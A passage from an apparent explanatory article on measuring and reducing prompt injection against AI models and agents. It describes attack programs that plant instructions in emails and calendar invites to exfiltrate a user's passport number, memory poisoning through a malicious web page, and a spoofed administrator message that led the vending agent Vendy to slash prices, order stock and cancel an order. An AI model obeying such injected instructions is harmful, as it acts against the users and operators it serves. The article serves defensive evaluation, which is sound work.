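| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The rate fell from 10.7 percent for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, a factor of about 7.6. Most of the gain came from the safeguards, since changing only them divides the rate by about 5.4 with either model, while changing only the model divides it by about 1.4.

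The smaller factor is also less certain, because the difference between 2.0 and 1.4 percent could easily be luck, even with Anthropic's large samples. The fall from 10.7 to 2.0 percent is too large to be luck. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 was no more robust than Sonnet 4, so a developer who upgrades to a newer model can't assume that it fixes the older one's weaknesses.

The safeguards that improved so much were classifiers, which scan all untrusted content in the model's input, and the steps that follow when a classifier flags something. Anthropic ran the same attacker against both generations of safeguards, so a change of attacker can't explain the improvement. However, the attacker used known techniques, and the engineers who improved the classifiers may have had them in mind.

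### Google's Gemini programme

Google DeepMind has attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. For some time, the models became much more capable without a similar gain in robustness, and better instruction-following occasionally made them easier to attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports what changed when Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks.

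In their tests, the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The text contains an injection, which is an instruction to send the attacker the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation. Three programs wrote the injections. TAP uses a model to write many versions and develop the most promising ones. Actor-critic uses one model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements. Beam search adds random word fragments to a plain instruction and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to follow it. The figures below are the success rates, in percent, of the best injection each program found.

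| Program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent. But an attacker can choose the program, and with TAP the calendar attack still worked almost every time. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and only part of the protection carried over. Beam search stopped working altogether on the calendar tool. Google ran these tests on the model alone, without the further guardrails in its products.

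Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time against the older model, but succeeded 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. They write that without new adaptive attacks they would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how robust Gemini 2.5 was.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model, did fairly well in Gray Swan's benchmark, but that result doesn't measure progress since Gemini 2.5 because the benchmark's attacks and scenarios differ from Google's.

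### Reasons to doubt the falling rates

All three companies sell what they tested and chose which results to publish. OpenAI gave no success rate for Atlas in December, but gave several favorable ones for GPT-5.6 in July. We would see the same pattern if a company published results only from the months when they were good.

On the other hand, the seller can see the model's hidden reasoning and run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours, roughly 80 chips running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Google and Anthropic have also published results that make their own models look bad, such as the 94.6 percent for Gemini 2.5. Me-too marketing therefore probably doesn't explain the whole record, though the published results can't show what the companies left out.

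A more serious worry is that repairs may protect only against the company's own attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. Google used the same attack programs for training and testing, and Shi and colleagues concede that they can't quantify the protection against other attacks. GPT-5.6's rate of under 4 percent has the same weakness, because GPT-Red was the attacker in both training and testing.

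OpenAI reports that in the contest scenarios, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human testers. But Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Automated attackers may have caught up since then, but a company that can afford it has good reason to use human testers as well.

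Such an attacker cannot find some kinds of fault. In October 2025, the security company LayerX described a malicious web page that could use a visitor's ChatGPT login to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory (Paz, 2025, *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*). The weakness was in how ChatGPT accepted a request from the browser. GPT-Red would not have found it, because it is allowed to change only a tool's result or a few files that the model reads. Training the model to distrust web pages would not have fixed it either.

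Outsiders have also continued to break Atlas since the December update. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a test in which LayerX got past the guardrails of Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers. LayerX, like OpenAI, has products to sell. In August, *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a hidden command in Hebrew had fooled Atlas and other AI browsers. These cases show that attacks still work, but not whether they have become rarer or harder to carry out.

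Old attacks can also produce a misleadingly low rate, as they did for Gemini 2.5 and in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8.

In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but won't fix the underlying problem until there are much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI agrees that nobody is likely to solve prompt injection fully, and hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more costly. Google's figures only partly support that hope. The programs' best injections worked less often against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0, but the programs still found a working injection for Gemini 2.5 in five of the six comparisons. They needed more queries to find their best injection than they had for Gemini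 2.0 in only one of those five.

OpenAI has since added limits of the kind Eriksen wants. An optional setting called Lockdown Mode switches off certain tools and restricts browsing to saved copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data out of OpenAI's network, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). The setting works the same way however persuasive the injection is, but it makes the agent less useful.

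### A fairer test of the repairs

To find out whether its own repairs worked, the travel company should keep a copy of the March version and attack it again in June, alongside the June version. It needs three sets of attacks: the ones it saved in March, new ones from its own automated attacker, and new ones from outside testers who took no part in the repairs. The figures below are invented.

| Attacks, all made in June | March version | June version |
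|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks | 20% | 1% |
| The company's own attacker, adapting to each version | 20% | 5% |
| Outside testers, adapting to each version | 24% | 15% |

The saved attacks mostly confirm that particular repairs still hold, even though their results make the problem look almost solved. The outside testers' results are the best estimate of the improvement, which is real but much smaller than the saved attacks suggest. If the testers had succeeded 24 percent of the time against both versions, the company would have learned that its repairs stopped only its own attacker. Comparing the testers' June result with one from March could hide a real improvement, because they may have learned better methods since then.

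The testers should not know which version they are attacking, and should spend the same time on each. Their fee should not depend on the result, and the company should promise beforehand to report every result to its managers. Detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 24 to 15 percent takes about 300 independent attempts per version. As with any attack test, the company also has to run its valid claims through both versions.

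Each published comparison meets some of these conditions. Anthropic ran one attacker against every combination of model and safeguards. Google let its attackers adapt to each model and kept one tool out of training. OpenAI held back attacks, tasks and a whole field, and reran attacks by human contestants, who had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. None of these comparisons had outside attackers who adapted to both the old and the new version.

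### What a developer can do without retraining the model

The travel company can't train Claude or Gemini, but it can build or buy safeguards around the model, and such safeguards produced the largest gain in the extension's figures. It still has to measure how well they work, because the old safeguards had achieved so little.

Adding a warning to the prompt can also help. Shi and colleagues placed one after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100 to 10.8 percent. Retraining without the warning left the rate at 94.6 percent, and retraining with the warning brought it down to 6.2 percent. The position seems to matter, because a description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the untrusted text, helped only slightly.

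The developers could therefore add a reminder after each hotel email that an email cannot authorise a refund, though they should expect it to help less than the warning did in Google's test. The researchers suspect the warning suits their simple test, in which the attack needs only one tool call, and they point out that some products must share private data with trusted parties. The reminder might also make the assistant reject honest claims like the one for the hotel night in Lisbon, where the hotel's email is part of the evidence.

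Ordinary code could have prevented an attack on Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy took messages from customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI reports that Vendy then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

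Software could have blocked all three actions, without a new model, by taking the sender's identity from the messaging system and ignoring any claim about it in the message. Fifty cents was also the lowest price the agent was allowed to set, and that limit, like the travel company's 200-euro limit, was too loose to prevent the loss.
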